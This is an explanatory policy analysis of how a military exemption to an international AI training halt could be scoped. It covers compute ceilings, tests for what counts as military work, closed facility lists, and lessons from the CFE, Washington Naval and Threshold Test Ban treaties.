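# Narrower military exemptions from an AI training halt: compute ceilings, deployment-only rules, time limits and reporting

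## What a military exemption from a training halt is, and who wants one

A training halt is an agreement between states not to train AI models above a stated amount of computation. A military exemption is a clause that frees some or all defence and intelligence work from the halt. No such halt is in force, so both exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners, which differ in how they treat the armed forces.

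A blanket exemption would exclude all of a defence ministry's AI work from the halt. Narrower versions would exclude only part of it. The parties could let armed forces train models up to a declared compute ceiling, or only adapt and run existing models. They could also give the exemption an expiry date, or make it conditional on confidential reports to an international body. How much each version would permit depends on what the halt forbids.

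### What a halt would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an unusually complete halt agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and notes on most of them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The rest of this discussion uses their draft as the reference halt.

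It has the United States and China leading a coalition of states. It uses two units to measure computing. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Above this line | What it covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | any training run | a ban |
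| 10^23 FLOP | further training of a finished model | a ban |
| 10^22 FLOP | any training run | a report beforehand, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| 16 H100-equivalents | any linked set of AI chips | a declared, monitored site and an entry in a register |

The ban starts slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. So the leading companies could not lawfully repeat their past training runs, let alone carry out larger ones.

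Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They limit the amount of arithmetic used in training instead, because a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance and an inspector can check the estimate. Checking is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. They drew the line at 16 partly because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

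The measure has a known weakness: better training methods can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets the coalition's technical body lower the thresholds. A military clause that left armed forces free to do this research could weaken the halt for everyone, even if they never trained a large model themselves.

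### Training a model, adapting it and running it

Developers first pre-train a model, using very large general datasets to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks or data, and reinforcement learning, which shifts the parameters toward behaviour that earns a reward. Deployment, or inference, means running the finished model without changing its parameters.

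Suppose an intelligence service takes a published model, fine-tunes it on intercepted messages and gives it to its analysts. It has done post-training and deployment but no pre-training. Under the reference halt, the fine-tuning would fall under the lower ban, at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. They do so because states cannot stop people from running models that are already public, but can stop them from making large changes to those models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the parameters of many of them.

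The draft sets no FLOP limit on deployment. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can check the connections, and slower cables can limit a cluster to inference. Scher and colleagues also judged, as of August 2025, that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, a halt must also control inference, which is harder to verify and more intrusive. The case for leaving deployment alone therefore weakens the longer states wait to agree.

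Even under the strictest reading of this draft, an army could run all its existing models, fine-tune them up to 10^23 FLOP (with approval above 10^22), and train small new ones. It would lose the next generation of large models and the privacy of its data centres, and a defence ministry might care more about the privacy. An exemption can free armed forces from the training limit, from inspections, or from both.

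### Drafts that bar the military and drafts that leave room

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes no military exemption. Its treaty would oblige states to prohibit the "civilian or military" development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, along with their deployment, transfer, possession and use. That goes further than MIRI's draft, since an army would have to give up large models it already had. (The two 10^24 thresholds are also measured differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or take the raw total, whichever is higher.) The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposes a conditional treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development once the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would "ideally" cover both civilian and military models, which suggests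 that the group expects to have to negotiate over this.

Those who would refuse everyone an exemption fear that people will lose control of an AI system, which could happen to a military as easily as to a company. They argue that if the limit is set where the danger begins, nobody can cross it safely, however good their security. A limit set well below that point will not last, because every government will have some critical project that it thinks deserves an exemption. Scher and colleagues share the premise, at least for superintelligence, and write that a breakout by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once.

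Before Miotti's treaty, he, Hausenloy and Dennis argued for one exception, a Multinational AGI Consortium that alone could work above the cap. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at roughly human level across most tasks.) Having one supervised project is meant to remove the reason to race. It would not satisfy a defence ministry that wants its own model, and the objection about losing control applies to a consortium too. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

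The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues exempts no one, but it allows flexibility in two places. Article IV lets the technical body authorise training runs that the ban would otherwise prohibit, for activities it deems safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The article neither lists military work nor rules it out, and the US or China could veto any such permission. Article VII, paragraph 5, allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around each visit. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. The coalition would still have to establish that no dangerous AI work went on there. They concede that uneven treatment could hurt the agreement if other parties found it unfair.

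Existing law is looser than any of these drafts. The European Union's AI Act excludes military use altogether. The Act is a weak precedent for a halt because it regulates products and services, but it does show that legislators habitually exempt defence.

These positions differ mainly over two questions. The first is how far the limit sits below the level of real danger. MIRI deliberately set its threshold low to leave a margin, so a military run somewhat above 10^24 FLOP would probably not cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows how far above it a run could safely go. The second is what would happen without the exemption. If the great powers would sign a full halt, any exemption only weakens it. If they would otherwise sign nothing, a halt that stops commercial laboratories but allows a little military training is much better than no halt, provided the military training stays small.

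### Why states would resist a full ban

No government is negotiating a halt, so none has yet had to ask for an exemption. The evidence about what governments would want is therefore indirect.

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. The declaration asked states to affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want restrictions but do not want to be restricted while an adversary is not. The abstentions are limited evidence of how the two countries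 view restrictions, because some delegates attributed the reluctance to strained relations between Washington and its European allies, and the United States had endorsed a vaguer text at an earlier summit. Still, a state that declines voluntary principles will probably resist allowing foreign inspectors into its military data centres.

Fear of falling behind is the main reason for wanting a military exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by policy, the implicit answer was as far as possible. If that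 is right, a halt that binds both sides equally would remove some of the reason for fear, but each side could still suspect the other of cheating, and that suspicion would naturally focus on an exemption for the armed forces.

A state that wins an exemption for its own armed forces also grants one to its rival's, so neither gains a lead. The race then moves into military institutions, which are harder for outsiders to observe.

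### Where US–China talks stand

The two governments whose consent matters most are talking about AI, but not about limits on training. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing an agenda of testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command,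 and incident warnings.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The US government thus treats computing capacity as a security matter, but it restricts only China's supply.

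The understanding between Trump and Xi lacks detail even on human control of military AI, its own subject. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. The understanding resembles Joe Biden's November 2024 agreement with Xi that humans would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both concern who gives the order, so an army could comply fully with either while training models of any size.

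Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A halt has some support in Washington, but it is far from government policy. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In early December, with a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year days away, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) listed recent contacts between the two militaries. These concerned unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, crisis communication, and a slow-moving memorandum on preventing accidents, but not training compute.

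### Four routes of leakage

Leakage is frontier AI development that continues despite the halt, either through the military exemption or using it as cover. It can happen in four ways.

The simplest problem is a compute limit set too high, because the exemption itself then permits the work and nobody breaks a rule. A state whose armed forces hold 20,000 H100-equivalents (the example state from here on) would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours if it used all of them on one run at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume. Its hardware would hardly constrain it, so the constraint would have to come from the compute limit in the exemption.

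Companies can also relabel civilian work as military. A company barred from training a large model for its customers could sign a defence contract, train much the same model under it, and later use the methods or the model in its products. This would take little dishonesty, since general-purpose models do have military uses. Scher and colleagues expect that without a halt, superintelligence would probably come from a private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. A military exemption would give companies and agencies a reason to form that partnership.

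A state may also leave work undeclared, either by hiding the site or by giving a false description of what it does at a declared one. This could happen without an exemption, but an exemption makes it easier to excuse. Under a full ban, an unregistered cluster found at an army base is a violation. If the halt has a military exemption, the state can claim that the work was exempt and that secrecy prevents it from showing why. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but that this might change as governments came to understand the stakes.

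The last route is to prepare for the day a rule ends. A state can obey every limit while it builds data centres, stores chips and assembles staff, then start a very large training run as soon as the rule lapses. MIRI's draft lets the coalition cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. It also requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the other parties can act to keep the departing state from retaining the capacity for superintelligence. If only the exemption has an expiry date, armed forces have an incentive to train early instead. Those that expect to lose their permission in three years have a strong reason to finish their largest runs before then.

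## Deciding which work counts as military

A drafter has to decide which work counts as military before choosing a compute ceiling or an expiry date, because those limits apply only to military work. All other work stays under the ordinary halt.

Whether work counts as military could depend on who runs the chips, who pays for the work, or what the model is for. The parties could also write a closed list of named facilities and exempt only the work done there. Any of these tests would be fairly easy to apply to a tank factory but harder to apply to AI, because armed forces now use the same models as everyone else.

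### How the US military gets its AI

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell their models to the public. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and, added a few hours later, Oracle. Some of these firms develop models, while others mainly supply chips or rent out data centres. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, describes the agreements as covering AI tools and infrastructure. The Pentagon's statement, quoted in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), permits "lawful operational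 use" and says that having several suppliers protects against dependence on one.

Outsiders know little about the terms of military AI contracts. Senator Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. If an exemption's boundary depended on contract terms, foreign inspectors would need documents that an American senator could not get.

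The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, makes this reliance on companies official policy. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but lets them use customised versions or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule as targeting companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Under a halt, the same pressure could push companies to do their largest training runs as government work.

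NSPM-11 also gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for advanced computing across the national security agencies, which should include new high-security AI computing facilities if Congress funds them. An exemption could identify such facilities clearly. The memorandum's definition of the "national security enterprise" is much vaguer. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or otherwise serves a national security role. The Energy Department has its own assignment to develop AI for national security missions with private partners. An exemption that used the memorandum's definition would have no clear limit, even within the government.

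The military usually becomes involved with a model after a company has pre-trained it, on the company's own chips, for customers of all kinds. An exemption for "military training" could cover only the adaptation that follows, or it could also cover the original run, which would exempt the company's largest project from the halt because one of its customers is an army.

### Who runs the chips, and who pays

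A test based on who runs the chips would exempt data centres operated by the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The exemption would include the secure facilities planned under NSPM-11, but not the company data centres where most of the training behind the US military's current models took place. Inspectors could check who operates a data centre fairly easily, since the reference halt's register of AI clusters could record each cluster's operator.

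A civilian developer could qualify as military under this test through a change of management on paper. The defence ministry could lease the company's cluster where it stands, put an officer in charge and hire the company's engineers to continue the same work. The parties could require that government staff control access, that no civilian customer share the site, and that the company take no trained model away. Each condition would help, but inspectors would have to verify each one inside a military building.

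A test based on who pays would exempt work that the defence budget funds, wherever it happens. That suits armed forces that rely on contractors, because it covers work done in a company's own data centre. It would not cover models that companies finance themselves and later license to the military. Mixed funding is a weakness, because a ministry could pay for a small part of a large training run and the company could then call the whole run defence work.

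Suppose a company in the example state owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and signs a modest defence contract. The armed forces' own 20,000 could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, at the efficiency assumed earlier. If the contract exempts the company's whole cluster, exempt capacity rises sixfold, to nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, with no new chips. Requiring the ministry to pay for most of a run would narrow this loophole, but the exemption would then depend on accounts kept by the company and the ministry, which would both want the run to qualify.

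### What the model is for

The European Union's AI Act defines its military exclusion by purpose. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" someone markets or uses them "exclusively" for defence, military or national security work, no matter what kind of organisation does it. The exclusion therefore doesn't depend on who the operator is, so a private company can qualify and a defence ministry can fall outside it. Under the words "in so far", it applies to a particular use and not to a whole product. Under the word "exclusively", it doesn't apply to anything that also has a civilian purpose.

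If a company sells one language model to both banks and an army, the Act's duties apply to the model as a civilian product, and selling to the army does not exempt the company. The army's own purely military version stays outside the Act. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, reads recital 24 of the Act as bringing a mixed-purpose system back within scope. The recital's opening sentence, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, does not repeat the article's word "exclusively", so the article's stricter wording matters.

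According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, it is hard to tell national security, which the EU AI Act excludes, from public security, which it does not. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University, who thinks the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. He notes that some European companies develop military AI and also supply police forces.

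The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human-rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, has a broader exemption. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence", with no equivalent of the word "exclusively". States may also leave out activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. A general-purpose training run with an army among its intended users arguably relates to national defence, so a halt that copied the defence wording would exempt a great deal of training.

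The AI Act's version is much tighter, but it suits products, which the rules can cover in one setting and not in another. A training run happens once, and the 10^25 FLOP it uses cannot be divided afterwards into military and civilian parts. Military and civilian runs may also look the same during training, since a general model for intelligence analysts and one for office workers could use nearly the same data. A purpose test on its own would therefore exempt any run that a developer declared to be military.

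"Exclusively" is still useful in a halt as a rule about the finished model. The parties could require that a model trained under the exemption never reach a civilian customer. A company would then have less to gain from calling its next commercial model a defence project, though its engineers could still use the training methods they learned in its other work.

### A closed list of facilities

With a closed list, the parties would name each exempt site in an annex, with its location, operator and number of chips. Only training runs at those sites would qualify, so military projects elsewhere, including work in a contractor's cloud, would not be exempt.

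A civilian developer could use the exemption if its government got the company's data centre added to the annex's list of exempt sites, which would need the other parties' consent. The company could also bring its staff, data and chips to a listed site and train there. To prevent the second route, the annex would need to state each site's address, limit its chips and ban civilian work there.

A closed list requires a state to ask the other parties before counting work as military. Under the other three tests, a state can sign a lease, award a contract or declare a purpose by itself, and the other parties can object only afterwards, if they find out. The best evidence that this difference matters comes from a treaty about tanks.

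### Soviet tanks in naval units

On 19 November 1990, 16 NATO states and six Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The two alliances had equal ceilings, and no single state could hold more than about a third of the combined total. The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, defines the weapons by their physical features, regardless of who owns them. A battle tank, for instance, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres.

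| Weapon | Ceiling per alliance | Ceiling per state | Soviet holdings declared, November 1990 | In Soviet naval units, left uncounted | Moved beyond the Urals before signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 20,694 | 933 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 29,348 | 1,725 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,828 | 1,080 | 25,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 6,445 | not in dispute | about 800 |
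| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,330 | not in dispute | no figure |

Under Article III, every weapon of these kinds in the area counts towards the ceilings unless it falls into one of seven categories. Weapons are exempt if they are still being manufactured, in historical collections, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, or crossing the area within seven days. Weapons "used exclusively for the purposes of research and development" are also exempt, as are some armoured vehicles and helicopters that belong to internal security forces.

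A state could use these categories only in line with its normal practice. The US government's commentary, FAS's *Article III*, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research before the treaty and then claimed 500. The claim would fail, or at least the state would have to explain it. A state could not exempt any tanks or artillery held by its internal security forces, and could exempt at most 1,000 of their armoured infantry fighting vehicles from the ceilings. In the American reading, a state that claimed an exemption had to prove that it applied.

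The Soviet Union found a gap anyway. Data exchanged the day before signature showed that the Soviet High Command had moved three army motor rifle divisions to naval command, with some of their equipment going to the naval infantry and some to a new coastal defence force. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the first Soviet declaration left out more than 6,000 weapons, and a corrected version in February 1991 still left out almost 5,500. The naval units held 3,738 of these. Most of the others were armoured personnel carriers used to guard the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based nuclear missiles. Moscow claimed that these carriers belonged in the internal security category.

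The other 21 signatories rejected this. According to FAS's treaty history, the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Bush also reportedly told Mikhail Gorbachev that the issue would block their planned summit, according to *The CFE Treaty* (Lowenthal, 1992), a report for the US Congress.

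The two governments settled the dispute in June 1991 without either giving up its reading of Article III. Under the legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow kept the naval units and their weapons but capped them. It also promised to cut its other forces by the same amount: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It would convert 753 of the vehicles, all of one type, into "look-alikes" that could not carry a full infantry squad and so did not count. Half of the remaining cuts in each category would take place inside the treaty area. For the other half, Moscow could withdraw the weapons and destroy an equal number further east. The naval units became open to challenge inspections, and the rocket forces kept a fixed 1,701 personnel carriers outside the ceilings.

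The declaration required all land-based equipment of the five kinds to count from then on, "irrespective of assignment", apart from the stated exceptions. The offsetting cuts cancelled about two-thirds of the disputed exemption, and a permanent cap limited most of the rest. The other states had leverage because they had not yet ratified the treaty. If the Soviet Union had reassigned the divisions a few years later, the other states would have had only the treaty's consultative group, where any member could block a decision.

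They had much less success with weapons that had already left the treaty area. Between January 1989 and the treaty's signing, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, outside that area. *The CFE Treaty* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1991) attributes this partly to Soviet withdrawals from Eastern Europe and partly to a wish to avoid destroying the weapons. A British minister told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty" but a cause for concern (Hansard, 1991).

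As a result, Lowenthal reports, the number of weapons the Soviet Union had to destroy or convert fell from 74,000 in January 1990 to 18,840. In a second declaration, the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved beyond the Urals, about a quarter of them. The pledge was political and not legally binding. Five years later, Russia agreed again to honour it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*.

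The treaty has since collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the United States suspended its participation in 2023, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The collapse had other causes and is not evidence against the counting rules.

### Which test leaks least

The Soviet manoeuvre relabelled weapons under an operator test by changing who commanded them. It drew a strong response because a tank in a naval unit is plainly still a tank, and because 21 governments had intelligence about how many tanks to expect. Chips give outsiders less evidence, since an H100 looks the same whether a bank or an army is using it. A halt with an operator test would therefore probably do worse than the CFE treaty. Tests of funding and purpose would do worse still, because they depend on documents and intentions that inspectors cannot photograph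 or count.

A closed list lets the least non-military work through the exemption. It has a partial precedent in the same treaty, which let states keep some weapons out of active units if they stored them at designated sites. Each site had to have reported coordinates, a continuous fence and no more than three gates, and could hold no active units. A state generally had to give 42 days' notice before taking weapons out. Inspectors only had to check whether the tanks were inside the fence, without judging what a general intended.

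The list still needs rules taken from the 1991 settlement. A state that wants to add 5,000 H100-equivalents to a listed site could have to retire or seal 5,000 elsewhere, so that relabelling a commercial cluster as military would not increase its total exempt compute. The parties should also set the baseline at a date before negotiations become serious. Otherwise a defence ministry could take over commercial data centres during the talks and present them at signing as long-standing military sites. The Soviet Union moved tanks out of the treaty area before signing, whereas states here would have an incentive to move chips into the exempt area.

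Under an offset rule, a company can still send its best engineers to a listed site to train the model it could not train at home. A closed list only limits how much of this can happen at once, and the ban on civilian use limits what the company can sell afterwards. The other tests set no limit on how much training can escape the halt by being relabelled as military.

### What the list would cost armed forces that rely on contractors

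Listing only government buildings would cause a moderate loss of computing power. If the example state keeps 12,000 of its 20,000 H100-equivalents in government buildings and rents the other 8,000 from a cloud company, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 23 hours on the listed chips, instead of 14 on all of them. The rented chips could still run finished models and do fine-tuning within the halt's ordinary limits.

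The larger drawback is the conditions under which companies would have to work. The Pentagon wants many suppliers, and eight companies now have agreements for its classified networks. If one of them wanted to train a large model for the military, it would have to do so in a government facility, with security-cleared staff and possibly with rivals working on the same premises. Companies guard their methods, so they might refuse. In the United States, those facilities also depend on money that Congress has not yet provided, so a closed list signed before they are built would exempt very little.

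Defence ministries would also dislike telling a rival where they train their models. The parties to the CFE treaty agreed to disclose where they stored tanks, but satellites could see those anyway. A state could show its list of military training sites only to the halt's inspectors, but outsiders would then find it harder to notice if the list included a company's data centre.

These burdens would fall unevenly. A state whose armed forces already train models at their own sites would give up little. The United States would have to rebuild part of its procurement, so its negotiators would have reason to ask for a long list that includes several commercial data centres, or for a funding test instead. A long list would allow much of the leakage the list was meant to prevent. A drafter who expects this request could offer a transition period in which named contractor sites stay on the list, each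 with a fixed number of chips and a removal date.

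## How numerical limits in arms-control treaties have held

A closed list that fixes the number of chips at each exempt site contains a numerical limit, and states have been subject to numerical limits on weapons for a century. Most of these limits cap a weapon that every party keeps, such as battleships or nuclear warheads. A few treaties prohibit something almost entirely and cap the small amount that states may keep for defence, research or training. These caps on exemptions are a closer model for a military clause in a training halt, but the caps on weapons that every party keeps show more clearly how governments build weapons when a limit constrains them.

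### Battleships and cruisers

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. Its text, published in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), set a total tonnage for each power's capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above eight inches. Tonnage meant standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. Almost every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but each power could build as many of them as it liked.

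The delegates chose tonnage because it was the simplest measure and a ship's guns, speed and armour usually increased with its weight. FLOP limits appeal to drafters for similar reasons.

The American delegation also wanted a limit on total cruiser tonnage, according to *Treaty Cruiser*. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, attributes the failure to agree on one to a dispute over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would use to hunt them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a size limit for each ship instead.

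First World War cruisers normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried six-inch guns. After 1922 the navies built up to the new limit of 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. When three of the powers met at Geneva in 1927 to discuss the problem, TIME counted how many such cruisers each navy had.

| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons | Cruisers, total tons | Cruisers at the size limit, 1927 |
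|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit | 2, both under construction |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit | 14 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | no limit | 4 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit | 3 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit | 2 |

These ships cost about $10 million each, and TIME estimated that the United States would have to spend at least $140 million on them if the conference extended the battleship ratio to cruisers.

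The treaty was not the only cause. Fanning shows that American naval planners had asked for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons in 1920 because they had few bases in the Pacific and needed long-range ships. The British Hawkins class had already reached 9,750 tons. But the treaty stopped most battleship building for ten years, which made cruisers more valuable, and it gave every navy the same size to aim at. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, the maximum size for each ship also became the minimum.

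The powers took eight years to close the gap. At Geneva, Britain proposed dividing cruisers into heavy and light types, as Szudarek describes, but the conference failed. The 1930 London treaty, which EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* summarises, capped total cruiser tonnage. The caps for heavy cruisers were 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. The three navies responded by building "light" cruisers as large as the heavy ones but with more guns, of about six inches. Japan later replaced the guns on its four Mogami-class light cruisers with eight-inch ones.

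Nobody inspected any of these ships. Each power reported the displacement, dimensions and dates of its new capital ships and carriers to the others, who could check the figures only by spying. Italy's Zara-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons. The United States used the treaty's own clauses to build heavier ships. One clause let each power convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, which, according to the U.S. Navy, encouraged signatories to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. Another allowed up to 3,000 additional tons on existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The U.S. Navy applied that allowance to its two conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, bringing each to about 36,000 tons.

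The battleship ceiling itself substantially limited capital ship tonnage. The treaty made the United States forgo 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), which also argues that the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines. Nearly all the tonnage that fell outside the limit was therefore in a type of ship whose total the powers had not capped, while lenient weighing accounted for a few thousand tons per ship.

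A ceiling on military training compute could repeat this mistake if it capped each training run but not the yearly total. At 10^25 FLOP per run, the example state could complete about 60 runs a year on its 20,000 H100-equivalents without breaking the rule.

### Underground nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the two countries had rewritten the rules for verifying compliance (dates from FAS).

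The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit came from a political bargain. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number for the two leaders to settle. A limit that allowed one-megaton tests would have been hard to justify to other countries, and he expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. Nobody had identified 150 kilotons as the point at which a test became dangerous. A drafter who sets a FLOP ceiling will have much the same problem of choosing a limit without a known danger point.

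Neither side could observe the yield of the other's tests directly. Seismologists estimated it from the magnitude of the tremor, using a relation of the form m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is a constant, and a is a constant that depends on the rock under the test site. The old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the hotter rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test registered a higher magnitude than an American test of the same yield. With b at about 0.75, a typical value, underestimating a by 0.23 doubles the estimated yield.

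That correction was disputed for years. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 to avoid challenging Moscow. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons, twice the limit, now passed as legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, argued that neglecting the geology had inflated estimates of Soviet yields and led to false accusations of cheating. The Reagan administration still described several Soviet tests as "a likely violation". FAS called this "demonstrably false" in 1988, citing a finding by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that the whole distribution of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

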